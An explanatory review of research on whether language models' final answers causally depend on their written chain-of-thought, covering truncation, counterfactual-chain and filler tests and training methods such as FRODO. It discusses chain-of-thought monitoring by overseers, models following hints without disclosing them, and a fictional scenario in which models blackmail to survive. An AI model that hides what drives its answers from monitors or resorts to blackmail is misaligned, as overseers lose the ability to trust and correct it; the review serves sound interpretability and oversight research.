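# Training language models so that their reasoning steps causally affect the final answer

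## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the reasoning?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer, usually in steps. Models that reason in writing score better on many tasks, especially in mathematics and science, and developers now train "reasoning models" that write long chains before they reply. The model does not necessarily reach its answer through this text, though readers tend to assume it does. A model may determine its answer from the question alone, write several sensible steps, and then give the answer it would have given without them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that the steps do not necessarily cause the answer just because they come before it.

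Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the final answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers measure it by keeping the question the same, deleting, shortening, corrupting or replacing the reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes. Some have also used the results to train models, to make the answer depend more on the reasoning.

### Other meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use the word "faithful" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

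A chain of reasoning can be correct throughout and have no influence on the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step of a clean chain, removed everything after it, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of questions correctly, but corrupting a step increased its preference for the correct answer by about half on average. On the same kind of puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B's preference fell by 84%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that Gemma's answers were independent of the steps.

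Other work checks whether evidence supports each step. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful if it uses only facts needed to answer the question. A checker can establish this by comparing the step with the evidence, without testing whether removing the step would change the answer. A model could therefore draw on the right document at every step and still take its answer from memory.

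People most often confuse dependence on the reasoning with disclosure, which is whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer. In a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and looks for cases where the model switches to A. The chain passes if it mentions the professor. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint. In 55.4% of them, the thinking text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither contained such words.

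A chain that doesn't mention a hint may still affect the answer, though. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain is a compressed account and will leave things out even when it affects the answer. Their hint test marked at least 80% of chains from three small models as unfaithful. They then replaced the marked chains with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than a fifth of the time, and for Llama-3.2-3B in up to 60% of cases with one type of hint. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint caught only 31% of real mentions, but the finding held when they kept only chains with no hint words.

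### Direct and indirect effects

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) represents this dependence as a causal graph with arrows from the question to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and directly from the question to the answer. The question's indirect effect on the answer is the part that passes through the written reasoning, and its direct effect is the part that bypasses it.

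One of their examples comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require a few facts to answer. The original question, X₀, is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The reasoning, R₀, describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire and the forge, which leads to "no". The altered question, X₁, replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Its reasoning, R₁, describes two sea gods with similar roles, which leads to "yes".

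To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters place R₁ under X₀. The model now has a question about Vulcan followed by reasoning that ends in "yes". R₁ serves here as a counterfactual chain, an altered chain that leads to a different answer to the same question. If the model switches to "yes", its answer followed the reasoning. If it stays with "no", it answered from the question. To measure the direct effect, they place the old reasoning R₀ under the new question X₁. Write Y₀₁ for the answer to question X₀ with reasoning R₁, and so on, and Acc for accuracy:

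indirect effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)]

direct effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)]

Paul and colleagues applied this to twelve models and concluded that models do not reliably use their reasoning steps. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given counterfactual reasoning. That figure matches the mean of its indirect effects on three tasks, which were 40.0 points on StrategyQA, 29.1 on a test of causal understanding and 21.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, the older ChatGPT's indirect effect was 56.3 points and its direct effect was only 1.0.

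Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones, as a good mathematician would, so the low GSM8K score is not purely a defect. Similarly, R₁ in the Poseidon example never mentions Vulcan, so a careful reader might well refuse to answer "yes" based on it. A high indirect effect means that the model follows the reasoning it is given, whether or not it should.

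The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards replies people prefer, makes models rely more on the question and less on their reasoning steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat follows this pattern, with an indirect effect of 1.4 on GSM8K against 27.5 for the base model, but ChatGPT does not on the same task, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. The indirect effect also seems to depend on the number of reasoning steps. For LLaMA-3-70B on GSM8K, it fell from 66.9 for problems with two steps to 37.5 for problems with six. The paper's second half proposes a training method, FRODO, intended to raise the indirect effect.

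Zaman and Srivastava used the same decomposition for hints. They gave the model the question without the hint, together with the chain it had written when the hint was present, and measured how much more probable the hinted answer became. For the professor hint, this indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three tasks, although the chains did not mention the hint. When the hint was in metadata that revealed the answer, most of its effect on the answer was direct rather than through the chain.

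### Early answers, planted mistakes and filler

Most later tests derive from those of Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic. They sampled 100 reasoning chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

Early answering, or the truncation test, cuts the chain after each sentence, starting with no sentences at all, and forces an answer each time. The experimenters then count how often the forced answer matches the one the model gives after the full chain. If m_L(t) is the share of matches for chains of L sentences when the model has seen a fraction t of the chain, and w_L is the share of chains with that length, the score is the area over the curve (AOC):

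AOC = Σ_L w_L ∫₀¹ (1 − m_L(t)) dt

A score of zero means the answer was the same wherever the reasoning was cut off, even with no reasoning at all. Higher scores mean the answer kept changing until late in the chain.

The added-mistakes test uses the same scoring. Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model writes the rest of the chain anew from there, which makes this a regeneration test. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not on the list, and chose 4.67%. The answer moved, though not to what the altered steps implied. (At least 80% of the planted errors were plausible mistakes, so some of the rest may not have been errors at all.)

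| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
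| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science tasks. How much the answers depended on the reasoning did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence score, yet reasoning raised its accuracy by only one point.

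Dependence on the reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the experimenters could set the difficulty, dependence fell as models grew and as sums got easier, probably because a model that can answer without its reasoning relies on it less. In contrast, Paul and colleagues found larger indirect effects in LLaMA-3-70B than in LLaMA-2-7B on all three of their tasks, but those two models differ in more than size.

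The filler-token test examines whether the chain helps only because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) gives the model more computation before it must answer. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with strings of dots up to the length of the longest real chain and found no gain in accuracy. They also reworded chains to test whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed.

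The filler result no longer holds for all models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning and found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Counting, dots and nonsense Latin worked about equally well. Filler gave several other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, no measurable gain on arithmetic, and it made Gemini 3 Pro much worse. Some models can therefore benefit from the extra tokens in a chain of thought without using their content.

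*CRoS* (2026) argues that truncation removes information along with the reasoning process, so a changed answer may reflect the loss of either or both. None of these tests shows the model's internal computation. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and say they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning process to compare with.

### What newer models do

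Early answering still works on models whose reasoning chains run to thousands of tokens. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues applied it after every sentence of reasoning to Qwen3 models of several sizes and to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The answer never changed from the one given with no reasoning in 50 to 68% of multiple-choice questions, 8 to 31% of problems with a numerical answer, and 87 to 99% of tasks that required picking a software tool from a list. The paper's headline figure, that answers change in only 32% of queries for Qwen3-4B, therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

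*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split by difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, forced answers were already accurate near the start of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started close to chance and improved as the chain went on.

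Even when reasoning helps, much of it comes after the model's answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only reasoning chains that had clearly improved the model's answer. The answer usually settled in one abrupt step, on average near the middle of the chain, and earlier in Gemma 4 than in GPT-OSS-20B. They call the steps after that point "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect, which is somewhat too strong. When they altered half the numbers in the later part of GPT-OSS-20B's chains on hard mathematics problems, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs. Altering half the numbers in the earlier part lowered this to 27%, but the model then saw only that part, whereas in the first test it could still use the intact early steps.

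The pattern from 2023 has largely held up. Models lean on their reasoning when they cannot do the task without it.

### Why overseers care, and what dependence leaves open

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, notes growing interest in using chains of thought for monitoring. A person or a second model reads the chain for faulty logic or signs of bad intent. This works only to the extent that the chain influences the decision. If the answer would be the same whatever the chain contained, a harmless-looking chain is poor evidence of a harmless decision, and correcting a mistake in the chain won't change the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the easy questions, a monitor reading the chain could identify the model's answer only well after forced answering had revealed it.

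An answer can depend on reasoning that is false. A model that accepts an error planted in its chain of thought and carries it through to a wrong answer depends heavily on that chain.

An answer can depend on reasoning that is incomplete. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres in one case and answered "no". In the other, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning across continents and again answered "no". Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of this behaviour ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Each "no" follows from the steps before it, and changing those steps might well have changed the answer.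 But the reasoning doesn't mention the model's bias towards "no", which seems to have led it to choose each argument. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of such biases inside models before the reasoning began, though they had not established the direction of causation.

An answer can also depend on some parts of the reasoning text more than others. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models interrupted after their first step could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers they eventually reached. Accuracy rose gradually with further steps, so the steps mattered while the model was writing them. When given a finished chain, however, models tended to copy the answer stated in it without reworking the steps. A test that alters a finished chain can therefore find that the answer depends strongly on the line that states it and very little on the rest of the reasoning.

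### The kinds of training involved

Methods that try to make answers depend more on the reasoning use three standard forms of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example texts, usually questions with reasoning and answers, to give a higher probability to each next token of the example. It learns to write reasoning that looks like the examples, but this training does nothing specific to make its answers depend on that reasoning unless someone chose or built the examples for that purpose.

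Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts for the same question x, a preferred text r_w and a rejected text r_l. It minimises −log σ(f(r_w, x) − f(r_l, x)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and f is a score derived from the model's own probabilities. This makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. Paul and colleagues, for example, pair correct reasoning chains with counterfactual and irrelevant ones.

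In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gui and colleagues build on, samples several attempts at each question and gives each the advantage A = (r − μ)/σ_r, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The usual choice is an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This is not enough to make the answer depend on the steps, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states.

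## How is a step's effect on the answer measured for training?

A training method has to score steps or chains automatically, thousands of times. Its designers choose what to change in the text, whether to keep the later steps, what to measure in the model afterwards, which answer to compare with, and where to use the score in training. These choices can determine whether a step looks essential or useless.

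A model is asked how many apples Tom ends up with if he starts with 20, gives away 8, then buys twice as many as he has left. It writes three steps and answers 36. An experimenter then changes the first step to 20 + 8 = 28.

| Test | Reasoning before the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chain) | 20 − 8 = 12; 2 × 12 = 24; 12 + 24 = 36 | 36 |
| Step one altered, later steps rewritten | 20 + 8 = 28; 2 × 28 = 56; 28 + 56 = 84 | 84 |
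| Step one altered, later steps kept | 20 + 8 = 28; 2 × 12 = 24; 12 + 24 = 36 | 36 |
| Chain cut after step one | 20 − 8 = 12 | 36, if the model can do the rest without writing it |

### What to change

The simplest change is to delete a step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Deletion needs no access to a model's internals, and it cost them one or two dollars per model and task. But it leaves a gap, since without step one the apples chain begins with an unexplained 12. Truncating the chain avoids the gap but also removes every later step.

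Other methods introduce an error into a step. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, swap operators, such as a plus for a minus. A checking program accepts the edit only if the original chain was valid and the altered one is not. In one of their examples, Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8, and the altered line reads "20 + 8 = 12 dollars left". An ordinary model still answered 12, which they count as ignoring the reasoning, while their trained model answered 28. But 12 is also the result written in the altered line. A model that uses its reasoning could copy that result and answer 12, or recalculate it and answer 28, so this edit doesn't cleanly separate models that use their reasoning from models that don't. Changing the result along with the operator, as in the apples example, removes the ambiguity.

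*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, drawn from a library of about 350,000 facts and equations sorted by topic. For each step, a program finds the closest topic, picks the fact in it that is least similar to the step, and has the model rewrite that fact in the step's style. Tom's first step might become 143 − 61 = 82. An irrelevant step like this tests whether the model needs the information in the original, while the false step 20 + 8 = 28 tests whether it follows false information. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might follow the false step but, when given the irrelevant one, work out the missing 12 from the question.

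An experimenter can also replace the whole chain. *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training a small model on a larger one's reasoning, gives the larger model a wrong answer as if it were correct and has it write reasoning to match. If told that Tom ends up with 84 apples, the larger model might write the chain with 28 and 56. Paul and colleagues also use whole counterfactual chains. Such a chain has no gaps or internal contradictions, and the experimenter knows which answer it should lead to. But replacing the whole chain can't show which step mattered, and the new chain conflicts with the question.

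*CRoS* instead keeps the content of every step and shuffles the order. The apples chain might then begin with 12 + 24 = 36 and end with 2 × 12 = 24. However, a model that copies the last number would then answer 24, so sensitivity to order doesn't prove that the model follows the logic.

### Whether to keep the later steps

In a regeneration test, the model rewrites the later steps, so Tom's total becomes 84 and step one counts as important. A fixed-suffix test leaves the later steps unchanged. Because 12 + 24 = 36 still comes just before the answer, the model answers 36 and step one appears to have no effect.

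Both results are right, because the tests measure different things. Regeneration measures the step's whole effect on the answer, including its effect through later steps. The fixed-suffix test measures only the effect that remains when the later steps are held fixed. Step one determines Tom's total entirely through steps two and three, so holding those steps fixed removes its effect. A low fixed-suffix score therefore doesn't show that a step had no effect on the answer.

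Swaroop and colleagues ran both tests and a truncation test on the same models. The table gives the average drop in the log-probability of the model's answer, for models they fine-tuned only on final answers. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Task | Regeneration | Fixed suffix | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
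| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

In all three tests, the models depended on their reasoning far more in arithmetic than in StrategyQA. Truncation gives the largest drops, as expected, because it also removes the line with the result. Swaroop and colleagues expect regeneration to score higher than the fixed-suffix test, and it usually does, but for Mistral on SVAMP it scored only half as high, possibly because a model that rewrites the later steps can correct the altered step.

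Regeneration also adds randomness. To build their training data, Swaroop and colleagues sampled the Qwen models' original chains at a temperature of 0.5 and the continuations at 1.6, so that the model would explore new directions instead of recovering its old answer. (A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common.) But a continuation sampled at 1.6 might go wrong even after an unaltered step, so part of the measured drop may come from the temperature. Regenerating from the original step at the same temperature would show how much.

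Truncation avoids invented text, but it measures the combined effect of all the reasoning from a given point onwards, so it can't isolate a step. Suppose the probability of answering 36 is 0.30 with no reasoning, 0.60 after step one, 0.90 after step two and 0.95 after step three. Steps one and two then seem to matter about equally. For a model that can't do any of this arithmetic without writing it down, the probabilities might instead be 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. Step three would then be credited with the whole increase, although the model could not have written it without the other two.

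### What to read from the model

The easiest measure is whether editing a step changes the answer. This works with any model, including those that only return text, but it misses smaller effects. If an edit lowers the probability of the answer 36 from 0.95 to 0.55, the model will usually still answer 36.

A log-probability score captures such shifts. If the probability of 36 falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the score is

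ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = ln 19 ≈ 2.9

which means that the answer has become 19 times less probable. The fall to 0.55 would score about 0.5. The score has no upper limit, so a fall to 0.0001 would score 9.2, though the model has effectively abandoned 36 in both cases. A few extreme edits can therefore dominate an average.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions and can't exceed one bit. Each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's answer and everything else. The divergence is 0.71 bits when the answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and 0.85 bits when it falls from 0.95 to 0.0001.

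Akter and colleagues compare the probabilities of all possible answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This also captures cases where the model becomes less certain or shifts probability among other answers. But none of these measures shows whether the new answer is the right one for the altered reasoning. A model that switches from 36 to 84 can get the same score as one that switches to 17, even though only the first has followed the altered step.

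### Whose answer, and which model reads the chain

The reference answer can be the model's own or the correct one. Suppose the model makes a mistake in step one and writes 20 − 8 = 13, then 2 × 13 = 26 and 13 + 26 = 39. Replacing the first step and regenerating the rest makes 39 much less probable, so the step scores high if the reference is the model's own answer, 39. If the reference is the correct answer, 36, the score is negative because the step made that answer less likely.

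Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure a step's effect on the model's own answer and ignore the effect's sign, because they want to know how much the model used the step, not whether it helped. This measure needs no answer key, but training on it could reward strong dependence on bad reasoning. *CRoS* also uses the model's own answer but gives its extra reward only when that answer is correct. Paul and colleagues measure changes in accuracy, so a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as no effect.

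Methods also differ in which model reads the altered chain. *Outcome Rewards* uses the model being trained. *CRoS* uses a frozen copy from before training, so the trained model can't raise its score just by becoming more sensitive to shuffled text. But the score then measures whether the chain affects the frozen copy's answer, which may differ from its effect on the trained model's answer.

### Where the score enters training

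The result of a test can become part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *SCOTT* trains the model to give the wrong answer that follows from a counterfactual chain, so the chain with 28 and 56 should lead to 84. Akter and colleagues instead subtract the divergence from the loss, which pushes the model away from 36 without specifying which answer it should give instead. *CASE* (2026) combines losses like these with an attention mask that stops the model from reading the instruction directly when it produces the answer.

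The score can also select training examples. Swaroop and colleagues keep altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8 and give more weight to those with higher scores. Another option is to use preference pairs, as Paul and colleagues do. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, as in *Outcome Rewards* and *CRoS*.

This choice limits the others. Using the score as a loss requires calculating how a small change in the model's parameters would change it, which is straightforward when the altered text is fixed and the model only assigns probabilities to it. Regeneration involves random sampling, which prevents this calculation, so it suits example selection and rewards better. A reward also has to take little compute, because training calculates it for every attempt.

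### Redundancy, repair and odd text

Tests that alter one step at a time can go wrong in both directions.

Two steps are redundant when either one is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the model adds a fourth step to the apples chain, a check that 3 × 12 = 36. If the experimenter alters only step three or only the check, the model still answers 36. Neither step then has a measured effect, although altering both might lower the probability of 36 from 0.95 to 0.05.

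Basu and Chakraborty's results for Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K may be an example of this. The model's accuracy was 2% without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing any one sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps and its content doesn't. But they also found that a single sentence alone was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time, as one would expect if many sentences carried the necessary content.

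Zhao and colleagues add a second test to catch redundant steps. They first alter a step but leave the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the step was necessary. They then alter all the earlier steps and compare the original step with an altered version, which shows whether the step can produce the answer without their support. The final score is the average size of the two effects. In the apples chain, the check would score 0 on the first test. On the second, it might raise the probability of 36 from 0.05 to 0.95, an effect of 0.90, for a final score of 0.45.

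Even with this second test, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues force an answer immediately after the step, so an early step can score zero because the model can't answer yet, whatever the step contains. But they also found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, so many low-scoring steps were dispensable.

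Another remedy is to edit several steps together. Akter and colleagues got their best results with two or three edits per chain. Swaroop and colleagues leave joint edits to future work.

Repair occurs when the model corrects the altered step. After 20 + 8 = 28, it might write "wait, he gives away 8, so he has 12 left" and continue to 36. The step scores zero, even though the model clearly detected the error and had to restate the correct number to use it. Swaroop and colleagues discard chains that score below 0.5 because the model has typically ignored or corrected the altered step. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

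In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure repair directly. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and check whether a sentence with a similar meaning appears later. If it does, they resample from that point, and repeat until the idea no longer appears. The number of attempts is the sentence's "resilience". They then compute the sentence's effect using only the chains that no longer contain its content.

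One experiment resampled sentences in the reasoning of four models, in a fictional scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Resampling a sentence only once made all types of sentence seem about equally important. Keeping the sentence's content from reappearing later showed that sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect than the rest. Content about the model's own survival stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove it, and had almost no effect on the decision.

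A one-step test also runs the opposite risk, that an alteration is so unnatural that the answer changes for that reason alone. Swaroop and colleagues discard scores above 8, where the answer has become about 3,000 times less probable, because those chains are typically incoherent. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that cutting the reasoning short changed many of a model's decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning therefore came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had some effect.

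Text that doesn't fit its context can also make a step's effect look too small. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had little effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit.

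A useful control is to reword a step without changing its meaning. If rewording a step as "20 take away 8 leaves 12" also changes Tom's total, the model is reacting to the wording. Akter and colleagues report such a test alongside their main score.

### Effect on the answer and progress towards the correct one

Process rewards, which score individual steps during training, sound similar but usually measure something else. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. A separate model, the prover, tries to finish the problem several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If Q(s, a) is the prover's success rate after step a, and V(s) is its success rate before that step, the progress is

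A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the prover solves the apples problem in 5 of 10 attempts from the question alone, in 8 of 10 after the step 20 − 8 = 12, and in 1 of 10 after the step 20 + 8 = 28. The correct step scores +0.3 and the wrong one −0.4. But both steps could affect the model's own answer equally, since the first leads to 36 and the second to 84.

The two measures can also differ for a correct step, because progress rewards can favour steps that the trained model doesn't use. For example, a model might be able to get the answer 36 from the question alone and still write 20 − 8 = 12. The step has no effect on the model's answer, but it earns a positive reward because it helps the prover.

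Setlur and colleagues use a separate prover because, if the model being trained acts as its own prover, standard training makes exactly the same updates as it would with an outcome reward alone. A very strong prover can solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so neither separates good steps from bad ones. The best provers fall in between and can even be weaker than the model being trained. With such provers, reinforcement learning on Gemma 2 models improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed five to six times fewer samples. The method does not test whether the answer depends on the written steps.

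### Cheaper attribution

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations per sentence, or 5,000 for a chain of 50 sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method that takes less compute and generates no new text. It uses forward passes, in which the model processes a text once and assigns a probability to every token.

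AttriCoT first divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, typically sentences or steps. It removes one unit, runs a forward pass over what remains, and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. It then restores the unit and removes the next. Finally, it fits a linear model for each output unit t:

log-probability of unit t ≈ γ_t + Σ_s α_{s,t} I(x_s) + Σ_τ β_{τ,t} I(y_τ)

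Here x_s are the units of the question and y_τ are the earlier units of the output. I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been removed. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γ_t is the estimated log-probability with all of these units removed.

The number of passes grows linearly with the number of units. The apples problem, with three units in the question, three steps and an answer, needs seven passes plus one for the original text. Each pass gives probabilities for all the later units, so the method estimates how every step affects each later step as well as the answer. This partly solves the fixed-suffix problem. Removing 20 − 8 = 12 may leave the probability of the final 36 unchanged, but it should make 2 × 12 = 24 less probable, and AttriCoT records that link.

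Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring units, up to a fifth of the total, and measuring how far the log-probability fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's rankings produced larger falls than those of its closest rival, the sentence-masking method Thought Anchors, for all four models. The margin ranged from 3% for Qwen3-8B to 19% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much less well. Like AttriCoT itself, the test removes text and measures probabilities, so it doesn't show whether regeneration would rank the steps the same way.

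AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, so it can underrate steps that are redundant with each other. In the apples chain with the extra check, both step three and the check would score zero for their effect on the answer. A variant with twice as many passes also removes random pairs. If it removed those two together and the log-probability fell by 2.9, a linear fit to the four combinations would give each step about 1.5. But in a text of 51 units, the variant has only about a 4% chance of removing any particular pair, and Wei and colleagues found that the extra passes improved their results only slightly.

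## Can a loss on altered reasoning make the answer follow the steps?

FRODO, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) and CASE apply a loss directly to altered reasoning. The model reads a question followed by an altered chain, and training changes the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Suppose the chain about Tom's apples is altered so that its steps give 28, 56 and then 84. FRODO and CASE would train the model to answer 84, while CSR would only push it away from the original answer, 36.

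### FRODO's two models

Paul and colleagues split the work between two small models, one that writes the reasoning and one that reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. They built these pairs from T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-3 generated the correct reasoning chains for the training set, and a language model prompted with a few handmade examples generated two counterfactual chains for each training question.

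The correct answer to the question about Poseidon and Vulcan is "no". A counterfactual chain falsely describes Vulcan as the god of the sea and leads to "yes". Unlike the chain about Neptune, this one is about the gods in the question, so "yes" follows from it.

The model that writes the reasoning is fine-tuned on correct chains, then trained with DPO to prefer them over counterfactual and irrelevant ones, which makes it less likely to put Vulcan in the sea. This loss doesn't include the answer, so the stage affects whether the reasoning is true and relevant, but not whether the answer depends on it. DPO also improved relevance only modestly in a manual check of 100 chains. On QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, 77% were relevant after DPO, compared with 74% after fine-tuning alone. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 59% and 54%.

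The second model's training is what bears on causal faithfulness. Write x for the question, r_w and y_w for the correct chain and its answer, and r_l and y_l for the counterfactual chain and its answer. The first two losses are

L_LM = −log P(y_w | x, r_w)

L_counter = −log P(y_l | x, r_l)

L_LM is ordinary training on the correct answer. L_counter trains the model to answer "yes" when it reads that Vulcan ruled the sea. SCOTT uses counterfactual chains the same way. Both losses use the same question, so a model that ignores the chain can't do well on both. At best, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which leaves each loss at ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that reads the chain can bring both losses close to zero.

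The third loss compares the score of the correct answer under the two chains. If h is the model's raw score for an answer before conversion to a probability, the indirect effect is

IE = h(x, r_w, y_w) − h(x, r_l, y_w)

Paul and colleagues want this gap to be large. But the conference version and the preprint by Paul and colleagues both print the loss as max(0, IE + m), with a margin m of 1. Minimising that would shrink the gap. If "no" scores 2.4 after the correct chain and 2.0 after the counterfactual one, IE is 0.4 and the printed loss is 1.4. It reaches zero only when IE has fallen to −1, at which point the model would favour "no" more strongly after reading that Vulcan ruled the sea. The form that does what they describe has a minus sign:

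L_PREF = max(0, m − IE)

In the example this loss is 0.6, and it falls to zero when IE rises to 1. The error seems to be in the formula, not the code, because dropping this loss in the experiments made the measured indirect effect smaller.

The full loss is a weighted sum of these three losses. On yes-or-no questions, L_counter and L_PREF have largely the same effect, since raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "no". With more options, L_counter raises the probability of the specific answer that the altered chain supports, while L_PREF only lowers the probability of the old answer.

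### How far FRODO raised the indirect effect

Paul and colleagues tested the answer model by giving it counterfactual chains written by GPT-4 and measuring the drop in accuracy. The baseline also used two models but trained them only on correct chains. The table shows the indirect effect in points for the version built on T5-3B.

| Training of the answer model | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
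| Correct chains only | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |

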